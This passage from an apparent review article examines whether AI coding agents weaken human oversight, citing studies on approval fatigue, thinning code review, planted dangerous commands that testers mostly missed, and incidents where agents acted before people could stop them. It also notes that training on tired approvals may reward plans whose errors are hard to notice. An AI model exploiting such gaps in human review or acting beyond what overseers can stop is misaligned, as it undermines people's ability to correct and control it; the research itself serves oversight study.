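| Writing the code | Both | AI | AI |
| Editing the files | Person | Person | AI |
| Running the tests | Person | Person | AI |
| Submitting the change | Person | Person | AI |

The AI's share of the work never shrinks from one column to the next, so an agent has a higher degree of automation than a chat assistant doing the same job.

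The 2014 meta-analysis located the danger at the boundary between helping people understand a situation and helping them choose what to do. It is less clear that agents cross this boundary, because coding tools were already recommending actions when they suggested lines of code, before agents existed. The other possible boundary, which fits the Berlin data slightly better, is where automation starts to carry actions out. Agents do cross that one, because they make the changes that a drafting assistant leaves to the developer.

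The degree of automation also varies a good deal within a single agent product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read the transcripts and judged who had made each decision. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, so the person still sets the direction in a typical session. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when people kept control of the "how", and about 16 when it made most of the decisions about what to do.

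### The argument that agents make people worse overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that Bainbridge's argument extends to agents. A person who used to do the work now approves it, and must judge each request as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. The agent produces more text and actions than anyone can review, and after many requests people start approving without looking. They also get less practice at doing the work themselves, so they become less able to spot a bad action or take over.

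Mitchell and colleagues raise a problem that older automation did not have. Companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward plans that are easy to approve, which will make errors harder to notice.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new data, and little of the evidence it cites is about agents. Some of that evidence comes from research on earlier automation, such as Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment. Some concerns AI that advises or drafts, including the disputed colonoscopy study and an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with and without AI. None of these studies involved people overseeing an agent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the essay experiment as suggestive at most,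 because it has not been peer reviewed and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", because most of the studies are about people who handed over a task, not people who spent their time checking someone else's work. A developer who reads an agent's code all day may lose some skill at writing code but keep, or even improve, the skill of finding faults in it.

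The paper's most direct evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. Passi worked on both papers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They preferred to plan the work with it beforehand, give it small tasks and review the results.

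Their reviews often relied on shortcuts. Some developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. Several found the agent's code hard to work on because they hadn't written it. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Another had given up on redirecting agents that went astray, and instead stopped them, rewrote the instruction and started again.

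These accounts fit the idea that people lose track of work they no longer do. But two of the developers' approaches may be sensible. One read every line of any code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed, or whether they would have missed fewer with a tool that only suggested lines.

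### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

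| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, allowed for company-wide changes, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. That is still a large improvement in routine output, although pull requests are only a rough measure of useful work.

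For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, which is roughly as many per reviewer as before. Reviewers kept up their usual amount of careful work, and the extra code got a quick approval, an automated review or both.

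When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have done so fairly carefully. They wrote about 9 percent more comments on them than on other changes of the same size, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first review to a merge.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some reassurance, because developers would have had to undo more changes if the thinner review had let through many obvious faults. But developers undo a change only after noticing a problem, so these figures leave out the errors that a lumberjack effect would make people miss. He and colleagues also warn that the company may have used the AI label more often for safer changes, and that their measures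 don't capture defects that take longer to surface.

### How often people stop a bad action

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. A careful person would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were bad, so this rate doesn't prove that people approve without thinking. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't agree to everything.

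Anthropic tested whether people check permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one normal request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

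Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing permission requests with this classifier. The testers worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up, with none of their own files at risk, and developers protecting their own projects might be more careful. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Even so, the low detection rate for a clearly dangerous command is the strongest evidence so far that approving an agent's actions one by one protects people poorly.

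The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, or 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, or 15 percent. Having testers review every command in addition to the classifier would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than one facing a long stream of them, but this test did not measure that.

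People may protect themselves in other ways as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeded 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions, and that these users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when it matters, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if people paid no more attention, because someone who has switched off approvals can only stop the agent by interrupting it.

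### Why agents might be different

The lumberjack effect is mainly a worry about systems that rarely fail, but AI agents often fail on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Decoder, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was nearly five hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

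People can't leave a system unattended if it succeeds only half the time. Margondai and colleagues report that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. They cite an analysis by Toby Ord that fits METR's data with a constant risk of failure throughout a task. An exact calculation with constant risk makes the 80 percent tasks about a third as long as the 50 percent tasks, and the 99 percent tasks about 1/69 as long. On that model, an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes. For an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks, the figure would be about 14 minutes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

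The lumberjack effect could appear on short tasks while agents still fail too often on long ones for anyone to trust them. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split their work into small pieces, on which an agent rarely fails, and they hardly watched it while it worked. As agents improve, more of the work will consist of tasks on which they rarely fail. Someone who sees an agent fail every other day has little reason to become complacent, and an early failure did make the Berlin students more careful, but the taxi experiment showed that frequent errors don't fully protect against complacency.

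Many of an agent's errors also never reach a person. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents corrected a substantial share of their own errors without help. They typically recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median recovery took two steps. However, Bengio and colleagues list recovering from basic errors in longer jobs among the things leading systems still struggle with. Self-correction reduces the number of failures, but the errors left for the person are those the agent could not fix or did not notice, which are probably harder to find than average.

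Software developers have other protections that a pilot lacks. They can run tests before merging a change, restore the old version afterwards, and usually take a day to read a pull request. These protections depend on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that only submits pull requests leaves time for review, while one that can delete a database may cause harm that nobody can undo. A faulty repair that overcharges customers who use two discount codes may also pass every test if nobody wrote a test for that case.

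*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives some idea of how these protections fail. In a collection of 695 incidents, 152 involved an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but people had no real chance to stop it, sometimes because the agent acted faster than anyone could react. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control. People therefore seem to lack attention or information more often than they lack time. However, a collection of incidents leaves out cases where a person caught the error in time, so it cannot show how often people recover.

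Some users could never have done the work themselves. In Anthropic's session data, people outside software occupations did nearly as well as software professionals. Among sessions that produced code, 29 percent of theirs ended in "verified success", compared with 34 percent for the professionals. Verified success means that the classifier judged that the person had achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. An accountant who cannot program can't take over the coding if they lose access to the agent. The lumberjack effect hardly applies to such a person's coding, but a failure can still leave them worse off than before they used the agent. If they have moved the payroll from a spreadsheet to a program they can't read, they may be unable to repair it on payday.

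### Who recovers when a session goes wrong

The same data contain the closest thing to a field measure of recovery. Anthropic identified sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or user complaints, and checked how they ended. It adjusted the figures for the type of work, its estimated value and several other differences.

| Outcome after trouble | Novices at the task | Experts at the task |
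|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | About 80% |
| Failed without writing any code | 19% | 5–7% |

Knowing the subject evidently helps people get an agent back on course, as Bainbridge would have predicted. If people lose that knowledge through long use of agents, recovery should get worse, but the figures compare different people and do not show what happens to any one person over time.

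Another result looks like the reverse of the lumberjack effect. Experts, who recovered more often, also delegated more at a time, setting off about 12 agent actions with each instruction, compared with about five for novices. Expertise is the obvious explanation for both, so showing the effect of delegation would require comparing equally expert people who delegated different amounts. AI rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went smoothly.

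### What a direct test would need

None of the work on agents compares a lower and a higher degree of automation both when the automation works and when it fails.

| Source | Are there different degrees of automation? | Routine performance | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Only before and after developers adopted AI | Pull requests per developer | Only errors that someone noticed |
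| Anthropic, approval test | No, testers against a classifier | Not reported for the test | Detection of a dangerous command, but no repair |
| Anthropic, session data | Yes, but not compared on recovery | Verified success | Outcome of sessions that hit trouble |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | No | Not measured | Developers' own accounts |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Not compared on recovery | Not measured | Incidents only |
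| *When to Intervene?* | No, different AI models | Not the focus | Agents recovering without a person |

He and colleagues come closest to measuring how agents affect routine performance, because their company moved toward more capable agents during the study. But developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the tools, the models and the company's code review process all changed in the same months. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of one model from that of the next, let alone the effect of suggested lines of code from that of an agent.

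A company of that size could run the experiment suggested earlier for AI assistants on its own developers, during ordinary work. It would randomly assign them to receive suggested lines, a drafted change or an agent's help, measure how quickly and accurately they make repairs, and plant the same harmless error in each kind of help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans. If 40 percent of developers caught the error in suggested lines and 20 percent caught it in an agent's work, the company would need about 80 developers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

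The developers would also have to correct the error, some with the AI still available and some without it. The first group would show whether people can redirect an agent after an error, and the second whether they understand the code well enough to continue alone.
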